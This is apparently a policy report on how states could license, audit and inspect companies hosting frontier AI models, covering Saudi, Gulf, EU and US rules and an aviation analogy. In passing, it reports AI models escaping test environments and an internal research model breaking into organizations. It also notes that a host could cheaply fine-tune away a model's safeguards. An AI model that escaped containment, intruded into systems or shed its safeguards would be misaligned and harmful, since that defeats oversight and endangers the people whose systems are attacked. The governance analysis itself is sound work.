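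Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. If enacted, it would take effect 60 days after publication in the Official Gazette. The Council of Ministers would have to name the authority in charge. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* mentions the technology commission and the Saudi data and AI authority as candidates.

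### A health ministry's model in Riyadh

Suppose state A is Saudi Arabia, the draft has become law, and Ostler's data hall is in Riyadh. The health ministry of state C wants to use Ostler's model to summarize patient records. The type of hub determines which officials could inspect the service.

With a private hub, C's government would have the most control. Ostler would have to wall off some of its machines for C alone, and C would be responsible for running them, presumably with Ostler as its contractor. C's inspectors could examine the records, the model and the machines. Saudi officials would have to stay out except in an emergency or as the agreement allowed. Arranging this would take a lot of diplomacy for one ministry that may need only ten chips, so C would probably want to move several ministries into the hub.

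With an extended hub, Ostler could serve all its clients in C from the same hall. C's government would sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and vouch for Ostler, and would then want to inspect it. Saudi Arabia could also sign such an agreement with a state other than the customer's own. If an American cloud company ran an extended hub under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the United States, American law would govern the service that C's ministry used. The patients' data would be in Saudi Arabia, and C's courts could be in a weaker position than Saudi or American courts.

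A virtual hub would suit Ostler's business best because it could serve customers from many approved states. A machine might process one request under C's law and another, a second later, under Japan's. C's authorities would have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over the ministry's content, so they could demand records of its requests.

It is less certain that they could inspect the model. According to Pinsent Masons, the draft defines content as the data and software that a customer or its users store, transmit or process through the hub. A model the ministry uploaded would probably count, but Ostler's own model fits the definition less well. C might therefore be able to read every prompt but unable to check whether Ostler had removed the model's safeguards.

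Saudi Arabia would presumably keep its authority over Ostler as a company. But CMS points out that, despite its name, the draft does not regulate AI. A Saudi inspector could enter the hall but might have no standard for judging the model. Saudi Arabia might also struggle to use its power against harmful content, because it would have left C to supervise that content. If the ministry's account were used to break into hospitals in another country, someone would have to tell the Saudi authorities.

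The United States would have a further claim if Ostler's chips came with license conditions like KAUST's. The conditions might require letting an American-approved consultant see who used the machines and why. C could object that the patient records are under its exclusive jurisdiction, or that a private hub is closed to outsiders. The three governments would have to settle this before the ministry sent its first request, perhaps by letting the consultant see the number of chips and the name of the ministry but no patient data. Terms like KAUST's would also forbid C's defense ministry from using the same machines.

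A hub would not protect the ministry from losing the model itself. Even if the hub kept its protection for 120 days, the developer in state B might withdraw a closed model the same evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026. With an open-weight model, the ministry would at least have time to move.

### Secrecy, paid auditors and American goodwill

Agreements with individual operators cover matters that the laws in Malaysia and Singapore do not. KAUST has to know who its users are and what they may not do, and it can refuse a project before it begins. The US government can adapt the conditions to each operator and enforce them by refusing the next license. For a state worried about a few very large hosts, this is probably the most thorough form of oversight in use.

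The secrecy makes that hard to confirm, because outsiders do not know what standard G42 has to meet. There are reasons to keep some of it confidential, since details of the security checks could help someone evade them. But KAUST has put its conditions of use online without obvious damage. G42 could do the same, and both could publish how many users they refuse and how many breaches they report. State C would then have some basis for deciding whether its own ministries should use these hosts.

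G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, writes in the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that G42 welcomes scrutiny and sees transparency as a continuing process. According to Finance Middle East, G42 has also adopted a safety framework for frontier models, with regular internal audits and yearly external reviews. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, which export controls on chips address only in part. These commitments are useful, but they do not address the complaint that outsiders cannot read the rules of the Regulated Technology Environment.

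Paying the auditor is a harder problem. Alvarez & Marsal counts the outside firm among an operator's costs, which suggests that the operator would pay. If the firm reports a serious breach, its client may lose a license and the firm may lose the contract. In the proposed design, the firm also helps plan the controls it later checks, so it would have to criticize its own work. Because few people have the skills, a handful of firms might audit most of the industry.

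The firm replies that private assessors already do similar work in insurance and large investments, and that they can adapt faster than a government agency. It wants accreditation and rules on conflicts of interest, but leaves the details to others. Approval by the Department of Commerce helps, because an auditor that hides a breach risks losing that approval. BIS could go further by choosing the auditor itself and billing the operator. It could also forbid auditors to review controls they helped design, and carry out some inspections itself.

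Operators that accept American conditions also depend on American policy, which has changed several times since January 2025. KAUST's terms refer to the "latest version" of its export license, so the list of approved users can change with each version. Alvarez & Marsal itself warns that partners will look elsewhere if the rules change fundamentally every four years. It argues that an operator's proven controls remain a credential after a change of government, and that computers on the operator's own premises are safer than a cloud service that the US government can cut off through the provider.

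The second argument holds for machines that already run an open-weight model, but it is weaker for an operator that wants a closed American model, more chips or a renewed license. The first argument depends on a future administration accepting its predecessor's checks, and the end of the validated data center program gives little reason to expect this.

The Gulf states have some bargaining power. In April 2026 the Chinese company Huawei extended its cloud service for AI models to nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. If American conditions become too burdensome, operators can threaten to buy more from Huawei. The US government may then hesitate to punish a breach, especially one that only its own approved consultant has seen.

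## The European Union: duties on the model's provider and on critical cloud suppliers

The EU applies general laws rather than conditions negotiated case by case, as with G42 and KAUST. None of these laws requires a license to host an AI model. For frontier models, the AI Act puts the duties on the model's "provider", usually the developer. Hosts mainly answer to cybersecurity authorities and, if enough banks depend on them, to financial supervisors.

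### Who counts as a model's provider

The AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. AWS did not develop Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic is the provider. Anthropic would probably still be the provider if AWS sold the model under an Amazon brand, because AWS still would not have developed it.

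The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer as the provider of its model even if it uploads the model to an online repository that another company runs. A developer can also place a model on the market by offering it over a network or through a cloud service, or by copying it onto a customer's machines. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

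After a model is first supplied in the EU, other companies can offer it without becoming its provider. The Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. A host that builds a chatbot around someone else's model and sells it in the EU is the provider of that system. It may have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and it has many more duties if the system is for a high-risk purpose such as hiring. It still does not have to find out whether the model can break into computers.

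According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's provider must write technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and give information about the model to companies that build on it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

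That infrastructure often belongs to a host. Anthropic has to ensure that Fable 5 is secure on AWS's machines, but the Act gives it no authority over AWS, so it has to rely on its contract with AWS.

### How a host can become the provider

A host may become a provider by modifying the model, though not every modification has this effect, according to the guidelines quoted by PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a modification qualifies if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the host can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

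Ostler's 4,000 chips perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations a day at the utilization assumed earlier. Suppose Ostler modifies a model with 100 billion parameters that took 10²⁶ operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

| What Ostler does | Operations | Limit | Provider under the rule of thumb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on 100 million tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
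| Trains it for 60 days on all 4,000 chips | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Does the same without knowing how much computing power trained the original | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

Removing safeguards is the most dangerous change in the table, and it takes the least computing power. Two chips could do it in about a day. The Commission could argue that this change significantly alters the systemic risk regardless of the computing power used, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But Ostler could reply that it had relied on the Commission's own guidelines.

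Even if a host becomes a provider, its duties cover only its modification of the model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The host would therefore add to the developer's documentation and would not have to describe the whole model.

### Foreign developers and models that nobody answers for

A developer outside the EU has the same duties as one inside if it places its model on the EU market. Before doing so, it must appoint an authorized representative in the EU. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. The representative must give up the role if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but the representative does not run the model and usually could not switch it off.

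Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk. They also have to provide less documentation. The AI Office may therefore have no one in the EU to contact about a smaller open-weight model from abroad.

A foreign developer can also exclude the EU market. If it does so clearly and another company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. This moves responsibility to a company the Commission can reach, but the rule may not work well for a host.

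Suppose a developer in state B publishes a model's weights under a license that forbids use in the EU, and Ostler offers the model to European clients anyway. Ostler could argue that it has built nothing, because it only answers requests with the bare model. It could also argue that it doesn't meet the Act's definition of a provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. If a court rejected these arguments, Ostler would have to document how the developer trained the model. Ostler doesn't know this, so its only realistic way to comply would be to stop offering the model.

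If the developer publishes the weights in the EU without excluding the EU market, it remains the provider, even if it has no office or income there. The Commission could fine the developer but might never collect the money. The Commission could also tell the developer to withdraw the model, but hosts would already have their own copies. The Act directs such a demand at the provider, so it does not clearly oblige anyone else to delete the weights.

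### What the Commission can do since August 2, 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models began on August 2, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. It can now do the following:

- Demand documents and other information from a model's provider.
- Evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access over a network or for the source code, and appoint outside experts.
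- Require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or access.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about those summaries and copyright.

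On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, though their published accounts from the summer do not mention these reports. But the Commission had no overview of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen called requests for information the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow.

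Irregular, the testing firm behind several of these incidents, is not a provider, and the Act does not require it to report to the AI Office. Virkkunen describes testing by outside experts as a duty for developers of the most capable models, but EU law sets no containment standard for the testing firms.

It is also unclear how far the duties extend to unreleased models. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) finds that the guidelines explain little about what a provider must do during development. If Anthropic never supplied its internal research model in the EU, for example, it could argue that it had no duty to report the intrusion by that model.

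### Evidence held by a host

The Act's articles on information requests and evaluations name the model's provider and its representative, but give the Commission no express power to demand a client's logs from a host that is neither. What the Commission can learn about the use of Fable 5 therefore depends on Anthropic's contract with each cloud company. For example, Anthropic may have records of requests made through Google Cloud or Microsoft, but normally not of those made through AWS.

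The Commission can ask AWS to cooperate voluntarily. It can also press Anthropic to negotiate better access, since providers of the most capable models must monitor them after release. With an open-weight model, there is often no contract to negotiate. National authorities can investigate a host that sells its own chatbot or other AI system, but this power doesn't cover a host that only sells access to a model.

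A short amendment could close this gap by extending the Commission's information requests to any company that runs the model in the EU. The Commission could send these requests without licensing hosts, but it would need to know who the hosts are, and a request about one model would not give it a list of them.

### A host in the EU whose clients are all outside it

Suppose state A is in the EU and state C is not. Ostler probably has no duties as a host under the AI Act, because it did not develop its model and supplies nothing to anyone in the EU. The Act would cover Ostler as a user if it applied an AI system to its own job applicants, but that use is unrelated to its clients.

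The developer in state B is a harder case. It may have placed the model on the EU market by copying the weights onto Ostler's machines, because the guidelines count copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as a way of doing so. But Orrick stresses that every example in the guidelines has to take place on the EU market. EU product law generally does not treat goods made for export as placed on that market, and the developer could argue that the model serves only people in C. This matters only if the developer does not supply the model anywhere else in the EU. Most frontier developers do supply their models elsewhere in the EU, so they already have the duties of a provider.

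Even if Ostler retrained the model far beyond the one-third limit, or trained a frontier model of its own, it would probably not be placing anything on the EU market as long as it sold access only in C. The Act would then not cover a frontier model built and run in the EU, because the Act, like Singapore's revenue test, depends on the domestic market.

The Act covers foreign companies that use an AI system if the output is used in the EU. A bank in C that used a system built on Ostler's model to assess loan applicants in the EU could therefore have duties under the Act, but the Commission could not use those duties to inspect Ostler.

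### Supervising hosts through their financial clients

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, protects banks, insurers and other financial companies from failures of the technology they depend on. It requires these companies to keep registers of their contracts for technology services, including the subcontractors behind their critical functions. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors used these registers to find suppliers that are critical for the whole industry.

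This is a sensible way to find hosts because customers tell their own supervisors whom they rely on, whereas Malaysia's trade ministry has to ask the data centers. A supervisor could learn of Ostler from a Dutch bank's register even if Ostler were outside the EU and had never dealt with a European authority.

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) mentions four criteria for deciding which suppliers are critical. In outline, they are:

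- how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, given the number and size of the clients
- how important those clients are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how difficult it would be to replace the supplier.

On November 18, 2025, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA. They include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* adds that the list includes data center operators. DORA therefore covers some companies that know very little about what their tenants' machines do.

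Each critical supplier gets a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can demand records, question staff and inspect business premises. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if it cannot get what it needs through the supplier's EU premises or subsidiary, the supplier consents, and the local authorities have been notified and do not object. The power to inspect would therefore be of little use in a hostile host state, whose authorities could object.

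DORA deals with this partly by barring financial companies from using a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The deadline for the first group of designated suppliers was November 18, 2026. The large American cloud companies already had European subsidiaries, so the rule will matter more for a new host.

A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection must pay up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. The maximum fine for the same company under the AI Act would be about €1.1 billion.

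The overseer's recommendations are not binding. A supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and the authorities can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. A cloud company would probably worry more about losing its European bank customers than about the daily penalty.

Ostler would not count as a critical supplier if only one of its clients were a bank. But if the bank used Ostler's model for a critical function, their contract would have to give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit Ostler. The bank would also need a plan for leaving the service, which would have been useful when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. These requirements work wherever the host is, without the host state's help. However, they depend on the host agreeing to the terms, and a host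 with only one small bank as a client may prefer to lose the contract.

DORA is meant to keep financial services running, and its supervisors have expertise in that. They can ask AWS how it would recover from an outage, but they have no mandate to find out whether a client outside finance is using a model to attack hospitals.

### Cybersecurity duties under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies to hosts more directly. Medium-sized and larger cloud and data center operators must manage their cyber risks, including those from their suppliers. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, give more details within 72 hours and normally send a final report within a month.

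NIS2 covers companies that provide services or carry out activities in the EU. Ostler does its work in state A, so having only foreign clients would probably not exempt it. It would almost certainly be large enough to be covered, given the value of 4,000 AI chips. Its service probably also qualifies, because cloud computing under NIS2 includes ready-made software that customers use over a network. Singapore's cloud license does not cover such software.

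| | AI Act, rules on models | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The model's provider | Financial companies and their critical suppliers | Cloud and data center operators, among others |
| Who enforces them | The Commission | Financial supervisors | For these operators, the state where they have their main establishment |
| Does it cover Ostler in the EU with only foreign clients? | Probably not | No, unless a client is an EU financial company | Probably yes |
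| Maximum penalty | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million | 1% of average daily turnover per day, for six months | For the most important companies, at least €10 million or 2% of annual turnover |

NIS2 thus gives state A a legal basis for inspecting Ostler's security. An inspector could ask who has access to the model's weights and whether a thief could copy them. But Ostler's duty to report covers only incidents with a significant impact on its own services. If a client used the model to break into a hospital in C, Ostler would probably not have to report it.

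The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes NIS2 as entirely focused on technical cybersecurity. The Commission wants the new law to deal with the separate risk that a foreign government could read data in Europe's clouds or interrupt the service.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission published the proposal on June 3, 2026, nine days before the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market. European companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

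Under the proposal, cloud companies could apply for recognition at one of four levels. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarizes what each level requires.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storing and processing data in the EU | The company itself |
| 2 | Independence from countries outside the EU, and openness about software suppliers | An outside auditor |
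| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff; the Commission can admit companies from approved countries | An outside auditor |
| 4 | Full control over the software supply chain, without foreign interference | An outside auditor |

Public bodies would normally have to buy cloud services that meet at least level 1. For activities that matter to public order, they would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment by their government. They could make exceptions if no suitable service existed or if the cost were disproportionate.

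A host could serve private clients without recognition, so recognition would not be a license to operate, but the procedure otherwise resembles licensing. The company would apply to the authority in the EU state where it has its main establishment. For levels 2 to 4, it would submit an audit report, and the authority would have 60 days to assess the evidence. The authorities of the other member states would then have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle a dispute. Small and medium-sized companies would get level 1 automatically, based on their own statement.

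The home state's authority could demand information, inspect premises, copy records and impose fines. If another member state suspected that a host no longer met its level, it could ask the home state to investigate and would normally get an answer within two months. Inside the EU, state C would therefore have a formal way to make state A investigate a host.

The rules for auditors address some of the conflicts of interest in the Gulf arrangements. The host would still pay, but the fee could not depend on the result. An auditor could not provide the host with other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, so a firm could not design a host's controls and then certify them straight away. Each positive audit would need a yearly review.

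The main limitation is that the auditors would check who can control the service or get at the data, not the model's safeguards. A host could own its machines, employ only EU citizens and reach a high level while running a model that has none. The draft does define frontier AI, but mainly to decide which European projects should get support and computing power.

A European host might also struggle to reach level 4 with a closed American model, because the developer would control an essential part of the software. Even with an open-weight model, the host might know little about how the developer trained it.

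### Objections to the proposal and the Commission's answers

Foreign companies would find the higher levels difficult. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU organizations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and consider it discriminatory. *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry association CCIA, calls in its subtitle for "preserving choice". The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA, 2026) welcomed the proposal as a response to the growing need for computing power.

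The Commission replies that the framework is open and non-discriminatory, and that companies from partner countries can qualify if they meet the required level. It estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4. Virkkunen says the US CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies.

American companies have reason to object. Level 3 would exclude them because of their ownership unless the Commission approved the United States. An approved country must not have measures that could force a cloud company to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of advanced technology. The United States would have difficulty meeting these conditions after the June 2026 order and the chip controls. The Commission's concern is therefore reasonable, but it applies to a much larger share of public contracts than the 1% that need level 4.

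Companies will also have to pay for audits and paperwork. The Commission expects them to recover some of this cost because a single EU framework would replace differing national rules. That would help cloud companies that sell in many member states more than those that sell in only one.

In November the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal added their own criticisms in a draft report. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says they fear "label shopping", in which companies would look for the easiest route to recognition. This is a real danger if one state has sole authority over a company and also wants its investment. The 60-day review would let other states object, but the two members also want common standards and accredited auditors.

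They would also extend the risk assessments to private companies in critical industries such as energy and transport. The Commission's draft leaves the assessments voluntary for these companies for now. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* notes that the stricter levels would apply only to a company's critical activities. An electricity company might need a recognized host for the software that balances its grid, but not for its payroll.

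The report is a draft, so Parliament still has to adopt a final position and agree on a text with the member states. Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. Member states would then have a year to name their authorities and complete the first risk assessments, and up to another 12 months to move public services to a suitable host. Some ministries could therefore still be using their current cloud companies in late 2029.

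## Should the host state license, and how could other states rely on it?

None of the host states described so far requires a company to get permission before running a frontier model for clients abroad. Singapore comes closest, but its cloud license depends on revenue from local users and serves mainly to prevent outages. Whether a host state should require a license depends on what it would add to the powers the state could have without one.

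### The argument for a license

The case for licensing by the host state consists of six premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that hosts a frontier model can cause serious damage if it removes the safeguards, lets somebody steal the weights or sells access to criminals.
2. If the company refuses to cooperate, somebody must be able to enter the site, seize the equipment and stop the service.
3. Only the host state can lawfully do these things.
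4. The host state cannot wait for clients to complain, because the harm may fall on people abroad who are not clients, and a client may be causing it.
5. The host state may not know that a host exists unless the host has to come forward.
6. The damage may be too severe for the state to act only afterwards.

Conclusion: the host state should require a license before a company may host a frontier model.

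The US order on Fable 5 is weak evidence against the claim that only the host state can stop the service, because the cloud companies in that case were American and cooperated. No developer could withdraw an open-weight model from Ostler's machines. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, which gives some support to the worry that nobody will complain.

Most of the premises, however, support something less than a license. A law could let inspectors enter any data hall and shut down any host, and the state could use a compulsory register to identify the hosts. Only the worry about severe damage justifies requiring permission in advance. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) links support for licensing to this worry, since liability applies only after harm occurs.

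Licensing is useful only if the authority can tell a dangerous applicant from a safe one. This is hard to do for models. Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, writes that the science of evaluating them is at an early stage and that even leading developers discover new abilities after release. A host is easier to judge. Before it opens, an inspector can check who has access to the weights, whether the host knows who its clients are, and whether it can cut one off at any hour.

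Smith suggests that each stage of a model's life could need its own license. In his example, Microsoft gets a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI gets one license to train a model there and another to release it. None of these licenses would cover Ostler, because it trains nothing and the developer holds the release license. If an open-weight model comes from abroad, A may not be able to reach its developer. A would then have to give the host the duties that Smith attaches to release, such as monitoring requests and answers for dangerous behavior.

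### Six objections to a host license

A licensing authority needs people who understand machine learning, and Smith writes that most of them work in industry and universities. He was writing about the US government, and a small host state would find it even harder to hire them. Supporters can reply that the skills needed to inspect a host are more common. Many auditors can check access controls, ownership documents and emergency plans, and a state can approve private firms to do these checks, as the United States did for KAUST. This works for security and customer checks, but it doesn't help A judge whether a modified model is still safe. A could leave that question out of the license at first, or borrow specialists from other states.

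Hosts may also complain about duplicated duties. If Ostler is in the EU, it probably has cybersecurity duties already, a client bank may have audit rights under DORA, and chip dealers ask about its clients' owners. But none of these arrangements requires anyone to check whether the model's safeguards are in place. A could accept existing certificates as evidence and ask only about what they don't cover. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification can reduce duplicated compliance costs for companies that sell in several countries. Ostler would get that benefit only if other states accepted A's license.

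The threat to move abroad is more serious. United Nations University warns that poorly coordinated AI rules could cause a regulatory "race to the bottom". *AI regulation*, an article on regulatory arbitrage, describes the basic game, in which a government regulates, a company complies or evades, and the government tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. A company that evades the rules normally risks losing customers in the regulating state, but Ostler has no customers in A to lose by leaving.

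Supporters can point out that a lease, a power contract and engineers with families make it hard for a host to leave, and that it would need a US license to take its chips to Malaysia. But Ostler could leave its chips where they are and rent others abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, mentions renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction as a way for developers to get around location checks. If A introduces a license alone, it is therefore likely to lose some of the hosts it most needs to inspect, unless client states treat unlicensed hosts less favorably.

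A license would cost small firms more relative to their size. Suppose that each year compliance costs every host $1 million and each chip brings in $15,000. Ostler, with 4,000 chips, would pay $250 per chip, or 1.7% of revenue. A rival with 400 chips would pay 17%, while a cloud company with 400,000 chips would pay about 0.02%. Smith accepts that excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

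It would be better to base the licensing requirement on the model than to exempt small firms, as is usually proposed, because ten chips are enough to run a dangerous model. The procedure should still be lighter for small hosts, with lower fees and a deadline for the authority's decision.

Clients in state C may worry more about their secrets, because an inspector from A who can read Ostler's logs can read what C's banks and ministries have asked the model. Supporters can answer that most checks don't require reading the content of the logs. The inspector can use test requests, look at how Ostler stores its records without opening them, and invite an official from C to be present. The law could require a court order for anything more. A state that wants to spy may do so without a licensing law, but the license would make it harder for Ostler to refuse an improper request, because it would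 need the same government's permission to operate.

A government could also use a license to punish hosts or clients it dislikes. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn that poorly designed controls on computing could concentrate power and harm privacy and the economy. The June 2026 order had already raised suspicions of a political motive. A licensing statute could set criteria for licensing decisions and let an emergency suspension lapse after two weeks unless a judge extends it. These protections depend on independent courts. They would also help Ostler more than its clients, who would have no service while the judge decided.

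### Four alternatives

Suppose Ostler runs an open-weight model, and one of its clients uses it to break into a hospital in state C.

| Alternative | What it could achieve here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with A and incident reports | A knows about Ostler and learns of the break-in once Ostler notices it | An unprepared host can open anyway |
| Audits ordered by A, without a license | An auditor may discover beforehand that Ostler keeps no records | A bad result has no automatic consequence |
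| A license from developer state B or client state C | B can withhold some inputs, such as chips; C can forbid its companies to use an unlicensed host | Neither can enter the data hall |
| Regulation of the developer alone | The developer may have to test the model before publishing the weights | The developer does not control what Ostler does with them |

Registration is the cheapest of the four and would fill the most obvious gap. A could check the register against records of chip imports. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists an international registry of AI chips among the proposals by Sastry and colleagues. It could reveal a hall of chips that no registered host had declared. Incident reports are less dependable, because Ostler can report only what it notices. It may see thousands of requests about computer security and not know that one of them concerns a real hospital.

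Audits would find some problems earlier. If A could also close a host after a bad audit, the result would be close to a license, except that A would have to act to stop a host, whereas under a license the host would need approval before opening. Suppose A has 60 hosts and two inspection teams that each need four weeks per host. The teams can inspect about 24 hosts a year, so visiting all of them takes two and a half years. A careless host could operate for that long under a register before anyone checked it, while a careful host might wait equally long to open under a license, unless A let it start on the basis of an outside audit.

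Licensing by another state works best when that state has something the host needs. The US uses this kind of power in its chip rules, and a large client state could require a license for access to its market. But if Ostler had clients in ten states, it might need ten licenses, and none of the licensing authorities could inspect the hall without A's consent.

Regulating only the developer makes sense for a closed model, since the developer can set conditions for every host. Congress is considering rules of this kind in the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the act on November 19, 2026. The act would set a federal minimum for the safeguards of powerful models, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). But a host that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards would undo much of the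 benefit.

For most hosts, registration and a power to inspect and close them would probably achieve much of what a license could, at lower cost. A license is easier to justify for hosts of the few models whose misuse could do great damage before an inspector arrived. A license may also be more useful to other states, because it shows that A checked the host before it opened.

### One host, many client states

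International cooperation seems more worthwhile for overseeing hosts than for many other AI issues. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines nine policy areas for four reasons states might cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to jurisdictions with looser rules, governments with unequal capacity, and rules that need to be compatible. It finds strong benefits from cooperating on the oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power. Model evaluations and incident monitoring also scored well.

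Cooperation would help here because a mistake at Ostler can harm people in C, Ostler can move its business elsewhere, A may lack specialists, and ten separate inspections would waste time. But the finding is only about where cooperation would help, and it does not establish that states should cooperate through licenses.

Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits in other areas, including data privacy and the distribution of chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organizations involved, concludes that states can leave these areas to national rules or cooperate less closely on them. This slightly weakens the case for enforcing international rules for hosts by withholding chips.

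### How aviation authorities trust foreign licenses

In international aviation, states have relied on each other's licenses for decades. An airliner and its pilots need certificates from the state where the aircraft is registered. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, other states must recognize these certificates if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. An airline can therefore fly to many countries without getting its pilots licensed in each one.

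ICAO also audits the authorities that issue the certificates to monitor whether states fulfill their duties to oversee safety, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* organizes these duties into eight "critical elements", which include adequate laws, qualified inspectors and the ability to get safety problems fixed. Even large states are audited. In July 2024, 12 auditors from 10 countries began a two-week audit of the United States with 790 questions, according to Reuters' *UN Aviation Council initiates audit of US air safety supervision* (2024). It was the country's first audit since 2007.

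The United States also makes its own checks. The crash of a Colombian airliner on Long Island in January 1990 raised questions about how well the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw foreign airlines, and the FAA set up an assessment program in 1992. As Airport Technology explains, the FAA assesses the foreign country's aviation authority against ICAO's standards. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)* lists typical failings, such as a shortage of trained inspectors or the lack of a system for certifying airlines. The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not.

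Foreign authorities restricted Pakistan's airlines after losing trust in its pilot licensing. In 2020 the FAA downgraded the country after revelations that hundreds of its commercial pilots had received faked licenses. Airfreight.news reports that the downgrade effectively prevented every Pakistani airline from adding flights to the United States. The US Transportation Department separately halted Pakistan International Airlines' operations, and the EU took similar action. These authorities acted quickly once the scandal was public, but pilots had already been using the faked licenses, which suggests that an audit of a licensing authority's procedures can miss fraud in individual licenses.

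A similar system for AI hosts would let state C assess A's licensing authority and then rely on the authority's licenses, without inspecting every host in A. If the authority had no qualified inspectors, C could stop companies in C from signing new contracts with any host in A. This would give A a reason to license properly, even though none of Ostler's clients are in A.

Hosting differs from aviation in two important ways. C can inspect any foreign airliner that lands there, but Ostler's machines never leave A. An airline's home state also has its own reason to want safe flights, because many of its citizens are on board, while A has no comparable interest in what Ostler's model does in C.

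Aviation also has technical standards built on decades of accident investigations, but states have not yet agreed on what makes a host of a frontier model safe. An aircraft changes little between inspections, while Ostler could replace its model in minutes without any change to its license.

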